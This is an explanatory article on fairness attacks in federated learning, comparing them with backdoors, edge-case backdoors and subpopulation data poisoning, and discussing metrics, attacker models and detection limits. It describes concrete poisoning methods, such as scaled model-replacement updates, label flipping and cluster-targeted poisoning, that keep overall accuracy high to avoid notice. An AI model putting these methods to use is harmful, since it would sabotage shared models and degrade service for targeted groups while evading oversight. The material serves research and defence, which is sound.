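# Fairness attacks on federated learning

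## How federated learning works and what a fair model means in it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. Phones, hospitals or companies each train a copy of the model on their own records, and a central server merges the copies. In a fairness attack, a participant deliberately tries to make the merged model work worse for some groups of data than for others. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* (Rance and Svoboda, 2025) gives the example of companies that jointly train a model to predict how pairs of molecules interact. One company could try to lower the model's accuracy on its competitors' drugs.

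### One round of training

The name and the standard procedure both come from a group at Google. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to learn from the photos and typed text on people's phones without collecting either. Their procedure, Federated Averaging or FedAvg, runs in rounds. The literature calls the participants clients, and one round goes like this:

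1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current global model. A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters; write $G_t$ for the list at round $t$.
2. Each chosen client $i$ trains that model on its own data, usually for several passes, and ends up with new parameters $c_i$.
3. The client sends its update to the server, either as $c_i$ or as the change $c_i - G_t$. The data stay where they are.
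4. The server combines the updates into $G_{t+1}$, and the next round begins.

FedAvg combines them by a weighted average. If $m$ clients take part, client $i$ holds $n_i$ examples and all of them together hold $n$, then

$$G_{t+1}=\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{n_i}{n}\,c_i \;=\; G_t+\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{n_i}{n}\,(c_i-G_t).$$

The two forms are equal because the weights add up to 1. The second form is useful for thinking about attacks because it shows each client's change to the old model, which FedAvg scales by the client's share of the data.

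Suppose three hospitals have 600, 300 and 100 patient records, and one parameter of the shared model is currently 2.0. After local training, the hospitals send back 2.4, 2.2 and 1.0 for that parameter. The new value is 0.6 × 2.4 + 0.3 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 2.2. The parameter increased even though the smallest hospital made the largest change, a decrease of 1.0. The server repeats this calculation for every parameter in the model, and even one of the small digit-recognition networks that McMahan and colleagues used has 1,663,370 parameters.

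Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks generally doesn't work, but it can when the networks start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate samples of 600 images each. When the two started from different random parameters, their average was a bad model. When they started from the same parameters, the average had a much lower loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) on the full training set than either model alone. So the server has to begin every round by sending the clients the same model, which means that an attacker among them always knows which parameters the honest ones started from.

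Clients make several passes before they report back because communication is the bottleneck, especially on phones. FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a baseline in which clients reported after every training step.

### What the server cannot see

The server receives only the parameters of each client's model. It can test a submitted model, but it cannot check whether the client trained on its real records, on a slanted selection of them, or on no data at all. Rance and Svoboda point out that different datasets can lead to the same parameters, so the server cannot determine from the parameters which data produced them.

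The server also typically lacks protected attributes, such as sex or race, and any demographic breakdown of the clients' data, according to *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 121 papers. So even an honest server may be unable to measure how well its model works for women or older patients.

Federated learning doesn't make the data perfectly private. McMahan and colleagues describe a simple text model in which the non-zero entries of an update reveal exactly which words the user typed. *Towards Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Federated Learning Framework* (2025) mentions membership inference, an attack that works out from the updates whether a particular record was in the training data. But a leak about one record doesn't give the server a way to verify that an update came from honest training, so a dishonest client can go undetected even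 when some of its private data leaks.

### Heterogeneity

Clients rarely hold the same kind of data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, sorts the differences into five kinds. People write the same words with different strokes. Almost all photographs of kangaroos come from Australia or zoos. Houses look different from one country to the next. Two people may finish the same sentence with different words. Some clients hold far more data than others.

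According to the 2019 survey, most experiments on artificially divided data imitate only label skew, by dividing the classes of an ordinary dataset unevenly among clients. Researchers have continued to simulate clients by splitting standard datasets. Taik and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the papers they reviewed tested their fairness methods on data from the domain in question.

When clients hold different kinds of data, their updates diverge. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) calls this effect client drift. Every client starts from the same model, but training moves each one toward the parameters that best fit its own data, and the server's average moves toward the average of those parameters. That average may not be the best model for all the clients together. Suppose two clients with equal amounts of data tune one parameter $x$, and their losses are $x^2$ and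 $9(x-1)^2$. The sum of the losses is smallest at $x = 0.9$, where it is 0.9. But if each client trains all the way to its own best value, they send back 0 and 1, and the server averages these to 0.5, where the summed loss is 2.5. *SCAFFOLD* proves that drift slows FedAvg down even when every client takes part in every round and uses all of its data at every step. Smaller training steps reduce the drift but require more rounds.

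Fairness depends on which clients the averaged model serves poorly. A client with unusual data sends an update that differs from the rest, and if it also holds few records, its update barely changes the average, as happened to the third hospital above. The server receives only the updates, 1.0 from this hospital and 2.4 and 2.2 from the others. The hospital may treat patients with a rare condition, or somebody there may want to damage the model. Robust aggregation, a family of combination rules meant to limit the influence of malicious clients, has to be applied without knowing which explanation is true.

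### Four measures of fairness

The word "fair" has many meanings in this literature. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) lists seven notions of fairness, including one about how long clients wait for their payments. Definitions about who gets to take part and what they earn for it have little to do with fairness attacks. The relevant definitions are four measures of how the finished model behaves, and papers on attacks and defences switch between them. In the formulas below, $Y$ is the true answer for a case, $\hat Y$ is the model's answer, and $A$ is the group the case belongs to, either 0 or 1.

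The measure closest to the definition of a fairness attack is accuracy disparity, the difference in accuracy between two subpopulations:

$$\big|\,P(\hat Y=Y\mid A=0)-P(\hat Y=Y\mid A=1)\,\big|.$$

A subpopulation can be any part of the data that shares an attribute, such as a sex, a type of drug or a class of image. For more than two subpopulations, *Evaluating attacks on fairness in Federated Learning* (Rance, 2024) defines a model as fair if the variance of its average losses on them is below some small $\varepsilon$.

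Other researchers compare clients instead of subpopulations. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, take the accuracies $a_1,\dots,a_m$ of one model on the test data of each of $m$ clients and mainly use their variance,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(a_k-\bar a)^2,$$

where $\bar a$ is the mean. They don't ask for zero. With data as varied as it is across a large network of phones, they argue, identical accuracy on every device makes no sense as a goal, and of two models the fairer is the one whose accuracies are more uniform.

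The other two measures come from work on decisions such as loans and hiring, where one answer ($\hat Y=1$) is the one people want. The demographic parity difference is the gap in how often each group gets it:

$$\big|\,P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)-P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)\,\big|.$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, had two complaints about demographic parity. A lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. And if the groups truly differ in how often they repay, even a model that is always right violates it. They proposed to look only at the people who deserve the positive answer, which gives the equal opportunity difference:

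$$\big|\,P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0,\,Y=1)-P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1,\,Y=1)\,\big|.$$

A stricter version, equalized odds, also requires equal rates among people with $Y=0$. The abbreviation EOD has two meanings in this literature. *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (Kasyap, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for equalized odds, while *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the equal opportunity difference.

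A small invented case shows how far the four can disagree. Two banks have trained a model together to decide on loans. Each bank tests it on 20 applicants, and the results at both banks happen to be the same:

| At each bank | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10 | 10 |
| Would repay | 5 | 4 |
| Would repay and get the loan | 5 | 3 |
| Would not repay and get the loan | 0 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 10 | 7 |

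The accuracy disparity is 30 percentage points, because the model is right about everyone in group 0 and 70% of group 1. The variance across clients is zero, because the model makes 17 correct decisions out of 20 at each bank. The demographic parity difference is also zero, because the model approves five loans out of ten in each group. The equal opportunity difference is 0.25, because the model turns away one in four of the people in group 1 who would repay. A perfect model would reduce the accuracy disparity and the equal opportunity difference to zero but raise the demographic parity difference to 0.1.

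A report that an attack "increased unfairness", or that a defence prevented it, means little unless the reader knows how fairness was measured. Variance in accuracy across clients is an especially poor measure for detecting attacks on groups. If every client holds the same mix of groups, an attack that ruins the model for one group lowers every client's accuracy by the same amount, so the variance doesn't change.

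A fairness measurement also depends on whose data is used. *FedFACT* (2025) separates global fairness, the disparity over all clients' data taken together, from local fairness, the disparity on each client's own data. A model can have no local disparity and still have a large global one. Suppose it approves every deserving applicant at one bank and half of them at another, with no difference between groups inside either bank. If 90% of the deserving applicants in group 0 go to the first bank and 90% of those in group 1 go to the second, the overall approval rates for deserving applicants are 95% and 55%. Each bank would report an equal opportunity difference of zero, but the difference across both banks is 0.40. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that a size-weighted average of local scores is only an estimate of the score for the whole population.

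### Why overall accuracy hides harm to small groups

The number that almost everyone watches during training is overall accuracy, and it is itself a weighted average. If a group makes up a share $s$ of the data,

$$\text{overall accuracy}=s\cdot a_{\text{group}}+(1-s)\cdot a_{\text{rest}}.$$

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on every group, and an attack reduces its accuracy to 0% on a group that makes up 4% of the data. Overall accuracy falls by 0.04 × 90 = 3.6 points, to 86.4%. On a test set of 1,000 examples, that is 36 extra mistakes, which could look like the result of a slightly worse training run, even though the model is now useless for everyone in the group. If accuracy on the other 96% of the data rose from 90% to 93.75% at the same time, overall accuracy would not change. The same attack on a group that makes up half of the data would lower overall accuracy by 45 points, which would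 be easy to notice.

Average accuracy over clients also doesn't show how much accuracy varies between them. Li and colleagues changed the training objective to give more weight to clients with a higher loss, which cut the variance of accuracy across devices by 45% on average while the overall average stayed the same. Models with the same average accuracy can therefore perform very differently for their worst-served users.

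### What the attacker can see and do

Most work on fairness attacks assumes roughly the same attacker, as does work on backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a chosen feature in the input). In Rance and Svoboda's version, the attacker sees the global model $G_t$ that the server sends out at the start of the round. It fully controls a few clients, either because it joined as an ordinary participant or because it took over someone else's device with malware. It cannot see honest clients' updates. The server can inspect every submitted model but isn't told which ones came from the attacker.

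An attacker with complete control can train on bad data, or skip training and submit any numbers it likes as $c_i$. An earlier preprint, *Attacks on Fairness in Federated Learning* (Rance and Svoboda, 2023), also lets the attacker choose the dataset size $n_i$ that it reports, and therefore its weight in the average. It also assumes that the attacker knows roughly how many honest clients there are.

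Papers differ on how many clients the attacker may control. The 2023 preprint assumes fewer than 10%, and Trivedi and colleagues allow any share below half. How much one client matters depends on the system, since one phone among millions has almost no weight and one bank among ten equal banks has a tenth of the total. Strangers can join a network of phones more easily than a consortium of banks, but Taik and colleagues observe that institutions training together often compete in the same market, which gives a member a reason to cheat.

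Trivedi and colleagues require each malicious client's model to have accuracy within a small margin of an honest model's, so that a server checking only accuracy would not detect the attack. Rance and Svoboda leave out this condition. The attacker has to hurt one group while keeping the model working for nearly everyone else, whereas without the condition it could let overall accuracy collapse.

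## How a fairness attack differs from a backdoor and from general poisoning

In Rance and Svoboda's definition of a fairness attack, the attacker wants the next global model to have high accuracy on a chosen part $D_T$ of the data $D$ and low accuracy on the rest, $D_N = D\setminus D_T$. In one of their examples, $D_T$ contains two classes of image and $D_N$ contains the other classes.

To build such a model, the attacker takes the current global model and trains it further on $D_T$ alone. The attacker doesn't have to teach it any wrong answers, because a model trained on only two classes tends to forget the rest. In their 2023 preprint, Rance and Svoboda found that this forgetting was generally enough to ruin accuracy on $D_N$. The attack is difficult because the server then averages the attacker's model with those of the honest clients.

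The 2023 preprint also points out that the attack is a poor way to get a good model for $D_T$, since the attacker could train one alone with less effort. The attacker gains only by harming competitors who need accuracy on $D_N$.

Other definitions are narrower. In *EAB-FL*, Meerza and Liu (2024) require overall accuracy to stay fairly high while accuracy for one demographic group falls. Trivedi and colleagues also require the attacker to keep accuracy near normal, and they class fairness poisoning as a special case of Byzantine behaviour (arbitrary misbehaviour by some participants).

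### Backdoors and untargeted poisoning

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard account of backdoors in federated learning. The attacker wants the global model to do its main task as well as before, but to give an answer the attacker chose whenever the input has a certain feature, the trigger. A pixel-pattern backdoor requires the attacker to edit the digital image when the model is in use, while a semantic backdoor responds to something already in the scene. The paper's backdoors made an image classifier label green cars as birds and a word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

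*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) introduced edge-case backdoors, which need no added trigger. The attacker collects natural but rare inputs, each with probability $P(x)\le p$ for some small $p>0$, gives them wrong labels and trains on a mixture of these and ordinary data. The researchers made classifiers label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks and sevens from old Swedish church records as ones. They also attacked models that classify photographs of people in traditional Cretan dress, judge the sentiment of tweets about the director Yorgos Lanthimos, and complete sentences about Athens. They could plant such backdoors when 0.5–1% of all clients were malicious.

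Untargeted poisoning has the simpler goal of making the model worse in general. A client can do this by adding random noise to its update.

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe poisoning attacks by two sets of data, one on which the attacker wants to do damage and one on which it wants to leave performance alone. An untargeted attack damages all the data and protects none. A backdoor attack protects all the natural data and damages copies of it with the trigger added. In these terms, a fairness attack damages $D_N$ and protects $D_T$, and both are parts of the natural data. (The word "target" can confuse here: Rance and Svoboda use it for the data that the attacker spares, and Jagielski and colleagues for the data that it harms.)

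The four attacks compare as follows:

| | Fairness attack | Trigger backdoor | Edge-case backdoor | Untargeted poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it add new behaviour? | Not necessarily; the model can simply lose accuracy on some groups | Yes, a chosen response to the trigger | Yes, chosen wrong answers on rare inputs | No |
| Does it affect ordinary inputs? | Yes, those from the harmed groups | Only if they contain the trigger | Only the rare ones | Yes, of every kind |
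| Do honest updates oppose it? | Yes, from every client that holds data on the harmed groups | Hardly | Weakly, from the few clients that hold such inputs | Yes |
| Can testing reveal it? | Yes, if somebody tests the right groups | Not with ordinary test data | Only if the test data include the rare inputs | Yes, overall accuracy falls |

### What the attacks change

A backdoor attack gives the model a new response to a trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did this with one malicious client in one round. Accuracy on the backdoor task (the share of triggered inputs that got the attacker's answer) rose immediately to almost 100%, and accuracy on the main task did not change. Standard backdoors also affect groups alike. *BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) tested one on a classifier of toxic comments and found that accuracy differed between groups by less than 0.2%.

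Whether a backdoor leaves main-task accuracy intact depends on when it is planted. Early in training, honest clients are still making large changes to the model. *Technical Report* (2022), a paper on strengthening backdoor attacks, found that backdoors planted at this stage usually caused a sudden drop in main-task accuracy, which then recovered gradually.

An edge-case backdoor makes a model misclassify inputs that a good classifier would normally get right, such as a photo of a Southwest Airlines plane. A fairness attack does this on a larger scale, and the attacker need not care which wrong answers the model gives. Both attacks cause wrong answers for people who have never heard of the attack, even if the attacker does nothing more after training. A pixel-pattern backdoor, by contrast, does no harm until somebody adds the pattern to an image.

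### Why honest clients oppose a fairness attack

As the model converges, each honest client still changes it to fit its own data, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe that these changes begin to cancel out. In FedAvg, the weighted sum of the honest clients' updates, $\sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}(c_i-G_t)$, gets close to zero.

A backdoored model can stay stable while honest clients train it, because they have no triggered inputs. On their data it makes no more errors than a clean model, so their training has no errors from the backdoor to correct. A model that is wrong about women can't stay stable, because every client with women's records measures large errors, and the corrections add up since they all push the model in the same direction.

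A toy model with two parameters shows the difference. The parameter $u$ controls the model's answers about women, and $v$ controls its answers to triggered inputs. On honest clients' data, the model does best with $u=1$, and $v$ has no effect. Each honest client's local training moves $u$ halfway to 1 and leaves $v$ unchanged. One of the ten equal-sized clients is malicious, and the model starts at $u=1$, $v=0$.

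Suppose the attacker wants a backdoor, which requires $v=1$. It sends $v=10$ while the other nine clients send 0, so the average is 1. Scaling up a change to offset the averaging is called model replacement. The honest clients then receive $v=1$ and send back $v=1$, so the backdoor remains even if the attacker never takes part again.

Now suppose the attacker wants $u=0$ instead. In the first round it sends −9, the others each send 1, and the average is 0. In the next round the honest clients start from 0 and each send 0.5. To keep $u$ at 0, the attacker has to send −4.5 in that round and every later one. If it drops out, $u$ rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and after five rounds the damage is almost gone.

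Rance and Svoboda write that attacks on fairness "prevent convergence". This is true in the toy model in the sense that the honest clients keep making large changes, which the attacker has to cancel each time. The global model may still look stable, because the parameter $u$ can stay at 0 for as long as the attacker likes.

A proof by Wang and colleagues gives a more exact condition for when a backdoor can coexist with the main task. One layer of a neural network multiplies its input vector $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$. An attacker who changes $W$ to $W+\Delta$ wants

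$$\Delta x = 0 \ \text{ for every ordinary } x, \qquad \Delta x = W e(x) \ \text{ for every backdoor input } x,$$

where $e(x)$ is a small change to $x$ that would have made the original model give the attacker's answer. If no input vector is a combination of the others, some $\Delta$ satisfies all of these conditions at once. The model then behaves exactly as before on ordinary inputs and as the attacker wishes on the rest. But if the attacker wants a wrong answer on an input that honest clients also hold, the same $x$ appears on both sides. It would need $\Delta x$ to be zero and not zero, and no change to the weights can achieve that. The proof also shows that as a backdoor input gets closer to an ordinary one, the attacker needs a larger change in the weights.

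Honest clients counteract an attack more when they hold more of the attacked data, or data very like it. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving honest clients some of the rare inputs with correct labels. They compared attackers that held all, half and a tenth of the rare examples. On all five tasks the backdoor became less effective as the honest clients' share grew, although it was still fairly strong when they held half. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found that a backdoor for green cars wore off faster than one for cars in front of striped walls. They suspect this happened because green cars looked more like the honest clients' data.

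Backdoors can also fade without any direct contradiction, because later training overwrites old behaviour. Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, studied backdoors in models that handle both text and images and that users train further after downloading. After two stages of further training on medical data, the effect of two older backdoors had fallen below 10 percentage points, while the effect of a backdoor designed to last was still above 27. A backdoor attacker may therefore also have to attack again, but has far less to undo than an attacker who makes a model wrong about half the population.

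By the same reasoning, a fairness attack on a group that few clients hold data on should meet little resistance. Rance and Svoboda ran their attack in every round, so their results don't show how fast a real model would recover after the attacker left. Meerza and Liu's attacker also computes a new malicious update each time it takes part, which lets it counteract any fairness correction by the server.

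### What testing can reveal

Rance and Svoboda argue that it is relatively easy to verify that a model is fair across groups named in advance. A tester compares the model's accuracy on labelled examples from each group. With 400 examples from a group and a true accuracy of 90%, the measured accuracy will usually be within three percentage points of the truth, regardless of the model's size. Xue and colleagues likewise say that ordinary fairness tests readily detect earlier fairness attacks, because the bias is visible on normal test data.

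For backdoors, Rance and Svoboda rely on Wang and colleagues, who argue that checking a model for every possible backdoor is computationally intractable. Suppose the tester has the network $f$ and a function $g$ that gives the correct answer for every input. The model has no backdoor if $f(x)=g(x)$ for every $x$. Wang and colleagues prove that deciding whether this holds is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

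The proof starts from 3-SAT, the well-known hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. It converts the formula into a network whose output differs from $g$ only if such a choice exists, so anyone who could always tell whether the network had a backdoor could solve 3-SAT. With 300 variables there are $2^{300}$ choices, far too many to try one by one.

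A second result by the same group concerns backdoors in extremely rare inputs. Many search methods follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input would change the output most. This doesn't help if the output is flat almost everywhere. For example, suppose a function of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1 is zero unless their average exceeds 0.75. A random input has a chance below $e^{-125}$ of landing in the non-zero region, and everywhere else the gradient is zero, so it can't guide the search.

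These results are weaker than they may sound. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a tester may still find many backdoors. The definition also counts any wrong answer as a backdoor, including an unintended error. Rance and Svoboda's comparison is also somewhat uneven, since it compares a short list of groups with every possible backdoor. Checking for one named backdoor, such as green cars, is as easy as checking one named group. If fairness had to be checked for every possible group, the task would be as hard as checking for every backdoor, because a "group" could be any set of inputs. Even ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, many with too few people to test.

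A fairness attack on a sizeable group still differs from a backdoor because it harms people who are already in the natural data. A large random sample will include some of them, whereas a backdoor's triggered inputs don't appear in a natural sample of any size. The tester only has to compare the right people, but that can be difficult in federated learning, because the server often doesn't know anyone's sex or race, and the tester may not know which competitors' drugs a drug company plans to attack.

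*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) studies hidden backdoors in networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, with some limits on the later layers. Whoever trains such a network can choose the matrix so that they know a secret vector $z$, and adding $z$ to any input leaves the output almost unchanged. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no one else can produce such pairs of inputs in a reasonable time. Backdoored and honest models have nearly the same probability distribution, so no test can reliably tell them apart, even with access to every weight and unlimited computing power.

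An attack of this kind could not also be a fairness attack on a testable group, because if no test can distinguish the two kinds of model, a test of accuracy on women, for example, can't either. The result also assumes that the attacker controls how the first layer is generated. In federated learning the server would normally control this, so the result doesn't show that a client could carry out the attack.

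### Is group membership a trigger?

A semantic backdoor can make a model misclassify green cars in unaltered photographs. A fairness attack can similarly make a model misclassify women, with membership of the group as the trigger. *XMAM* (2022), a paper on detecting backdoors, defines a backdoor attack as manipulating a model's performance "on special types of data", which would also cover fairness attacks.

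In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) also give reasons to doubt that triggers differ from natural features. They pasted hats onto training images of cats without changing the labels. The trained model was then more likely to classify a picture of something else as a cat if they added a hat to it. They could exploit a natural feature in the same way, as adding a tennis ball to an image made an ordinary classifier more likely to classify it as "tennis ball". They conclude that nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

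Luo and Shu's definition, however, separates the two attacks without saying anything about what a trigger looks like. Let $\Phi(D)$ be the accuracy disparity between two groups on the data $D$, and let $\tau(D)$ be the same data with the trigger added. They study backdoors that discriminate against one group, for which

$$\Phi(D)\approx 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi(\tau(D))\gg 0.$$

A backdoored model is fair until the trigger appears, whereas a fairness attack makes the model unfair on unaltered data, so $\Phi(D)$ is large. The attack needs no trigger because the attribute it targets, such as a patient's sex, is already part of the record. A test on unaltered records is therefore enough to expose the attack.

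Xue and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a model can learn a trigger without learning which group it was meant for. They wanted a classifier to let through toxic comments about one religious group only when a trigger was present. They added the trigger to training comments about that group, with false labels, but the classifier also responded to the trigger in comments about other groups. To prevent this, they had to add the trigger to correctly labelled comments about other groups. This lowered the success rate on the intended group from 97.6% to 79.5%, so they optimised the trigger to make up for the loss.

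Group membership can therefore be called a trigger, but the label is unhelpful because it hides the fact that a tester can find a fairness attack, but not a backdoor, with ordinary data. A backdoor triggered by green cars is an awkward case, because green cars occur naturally and a tester who thought to compare them with other cars would find a large disparity. The backdoor goes unnoticed because green cars are rare and nobody thinks of them as a group.

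### Are edge-case backdoors fairness attacks?

Wang and colleagues connect edge-case backdoors with fairness. They expect such backdoors to affect few people, but disproportionately those in small groups, such as an ethnic group in photographs or people whose handwriting style is uncommon in the United States. A classifier that fails on photographs of people in Cretan dress has high accuracy on most of the data and low accuracy on a small part of it. If $D_N$ is the set of those photographs, this is what Rance and Svoboda's definition requires.

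One argument against counting edge-case backdoors as fairness attacks is that the backdoor attacker wants a particular wrong answer, whereas a fairness attacker only wants accuracy to be low. Another is that a Southwest plane isn't a member of any group that fairness is supposed to protect. A fairness test on the standard dataset would also have shown no disparity, because the Southwest images were not in it.

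None of these arguments excludes every case. An attacker can choose a specific wrong answer, such as "high risk" for every applicant from one neighbourhood, and still be attacking fairness. The objection about planes doesn't apply to people in Cretan dress. The lack of suitable test data makes the harm harder to detect but doesn't reduce it. An edge-case backdoor whose rare inputs come from an identifiable group of people is both a backdoor and a fairness attack.

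Attacks on a rare group are especially dangerous because they combine the advantages of a fairness attack and a backdoor. They harm people in the group during ordinary use, as any fairness attack does, but few honest clients have data that would correct the model, and a standard test set may not include the group at all. As the group becomes more common, more honest clients have data that counteracts the attack, and more test sets include the group.

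### Is it unfairness or sabotage to ruin eight classes out of ten?

In Rance and Svoboda's main image experiment, the attack preserved accuracy on two classes and ruined it on the other eight, which cut overall accuracy from over 90% to about 18%. Their 2023 preprint describes the attack as "primarily a denial of service" on the data outside the chosen classes. It would also fail to meet the narrower definitions of a fairness attack, which don't allow accuracy to collapse. Kasyap and colleagues object to training on only one part of the data, as Rance and Svoboda's attacker does, because the resulting poor predictions make the attack easier to detect.

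This attack can be called unfairness because the attacker chooses which classes the model still works for, whereas an untargeted attacker has no reason to protect any class. Here the model keeps working for two classes. If those were one company's drugs and the other eight were its competitors', the company would have the advantage it wanted.

The size of the accuracy disparity can't distinguish a fairness attack from general poisoning. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on each of ten equally common classes. An attack that reduces accuracy to zero on one class lowers overall accuracy to 81%, while an attack that does this to eight classes lowers it to 18%. In both cases, the disparity between the affected classes and the others is 90 percentage points.

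It makes sense to call the attack on eight classes both unfairness and sabotage. It fits Rance and Svoboda's definition, and it shows that an attacker can control which groups lose accuracy. But even a server that monitored only overall accuracy would detect the attack at once and could return to an earlier model. Rance and Svoboda acknowledge that a subtler version may be preferable in practice, and the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could harm a small group undetected.

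## Poisoning aimed at small groups, and why some are easier to harm

Researchers first studied poisoning aimed at a subpopulation in models trained in one place, on a single dataset. The attacker there is weaker than a malicious client in federated learning. Jagielski and colleagues assume that the attacker can add examples to the training data but can't change the model or see the rest of the data. Someone could add examples by posting links on Reddit, for instance, since OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Jagielski and colleagues also assume that the attacker has its own sample of similar data, on which it can train practice models.

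Let $f$ be the model trained on clean data and $f_p$ the model trained on poisoned data. The target damage to a group $S$ is the increase in its error rate,

$$P(f_p(x)\neq y \mid x\in S)-P(f(x)\neq y \mid x\in S),$$

and the collateral damage is the same difference for everyone outside $S$.

### Choosing a group and poisoning it

Jagielski and colleagues give two ways to choose the group. FeatureMatch selects everyone with a certain combination of recorded attributes, such as race and age. ClusterMatch needs no such records. The attacker runs its sample through a practice network, sorts the examples into 100 clusters by how similar one layer's outputs are, and attacks one of the clusters.

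ClusterMatch usually did more damage, especially with clusters from the network's last layer. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the five worst-hit clusters from that layer had an average target damage of 32.7 percentage points, compared with 18.7 for clusters of raw pixels. A group is apparently easier to poison if the network represents its members similarly.

To poison the group, the attacker takes examples of it from its own sample, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training data. The strength of the attack is the ratio $\alpha$ of poisoned to genuine examples of the group, so an attack with $\alpha=2$ on a group of 50 adds 100 examples. With $\alpha=1$, the average results for the five worst-hit clusters were:

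| Dataset and task | Accuracy before the attack | Target damage (points) | Collateral damage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, objects and animals | 86.3% | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace, gender from photographs of faces | 96.3% | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| Adult, whether a person earns over $50,000 | 83.7% | 34.3 | 1.4 |
| IMDB, whether a film review is positive | 91.3% | 12.9 | 0.5 |

These are the worst cases, and most clusters were harmed less. In the most extreme case, adding 126 images to a training set of 25,000 raised the error on a CIFAR-10 cluster by 74 points.

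Attacks on demographic groups also worked. On Adult, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. On UTKFace, accuracy for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60 fell from 100% to 60%, although the model received only pixels, without anyone's age or race. Accuracy for this second group fell by exactly 40 points at every attack strength, which suggests that the test set contained very few of its members.

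More recent experiments also show that a few wrong labels can make a model misclassify most of a small class. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) flipped 48 training labels, 0.5% of the total, from "truck" to "car". The model then classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so overall accuracy should have fallen by almost three points if the model had recognised trucks well before the attack. Either the model already recognised trucks poorly, or its accuracy on other vehicles improved by chance.

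*(A)iSpy* (2026) tested an attacker who controls the training software and changes labels in memory during the last two passes over the data. The attack caused the model to give almost the whole targeted cluster the wrong label, with little effect on the rest. A malicious client has this kind of control over its own training, but not over other clients' training.

### A theorem that no defence is possible

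Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learning algorithms can't be defended against this attack. They assume that:

- the data consist of $k$ groups that don't overlap, and the learner knows which group each example belongs to;
- there are two possible labels;
- the learner gives one answer for a whole group, and chooses whichever label is more common among that group's training examples. They call such a learner locally dependent, because data from other groups have no influence on the answer.

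The attacker takes the smallest group and adds a copy of each of its examples with the opposite label. Every example in the group now appears once with each label, so the training data would be the same if the false labels were the true ones. No algorithm that has only these data can determine which labels are genuine, and one more poisoned example gives the false label a majority.

With $n$ examples in total, the smallest of $k$ groups has at most $n/k$, so the attacker needs about that many at most. It usually needs far fewer. If the group's expected share of the data is $s$, then $2sn$ poisoned examples are very likely to be enough. For 1,000 examples in five groups, the smallest with a share of 1%, this reduces the number from 200 to 20. (The paper puts the probability at $1-e^{-sn/2}$, or 99.3% here, but this misstates a standard inequality, which has $sn/3$ in the exponent and gives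 96.4%. The exact probability in this example is above 99%.)

The proof assumes a defender who has only the training data. A small set of examples with trusted labels, or a person who looked at the photographs, would resolve the ambiguity. Jagielski and colleagues suggest using a carefully annotated test set to get around their result, but the defender would have to know which groups to include. In federated learning, the server can't look at the training examples.

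The assumption of local dependence is also strong. According to Jagielski and colleagues, earlier theory shows that it holds for nearest-neighbour methods, mixture models and some linear models with more parameters than they need. For neural networks in general, the assumption is a conjecture. If it held exactly, an attack with $\alpha=2$ would make the model wrong about everyone in the group, but accuracy never fell to zero in their experiments. Real groups also overlap, so data about other women, or other people over 60, can help a model classify a woman over 60 even if most of the labels for her own group are false.

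Existing defences sometimes failed in practice. TRIM repeatedly removes the training examples with the highest loss. On UTKFace it reduced the damage to one group from 48 points to −2, but raised the damage to another from 24 to 26. It can increase the damage when poisoned examples outnumber genuine ones, because the model then fits the poison and TRIM removes the genuine examples, which have the higher loss. Activation clustering, a defence designed for backdoors, found every poisoned example on UTKFace. But it also discarded so much genuine data, 25.7% of the training set in all, that the damage fell only from 22.2 points to 18.8.

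### Why some groups are easier to harm

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) looked for properties that make a group easy to poison. They attacked a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. In their attack, which is stronger than label flipping, the attacker picks a target model and adds training examples that pull the victim's model towards it. They measured difficulty by the number of poisoned examples, as a share of the clean training set, needed to make the model misclassify half of the group.

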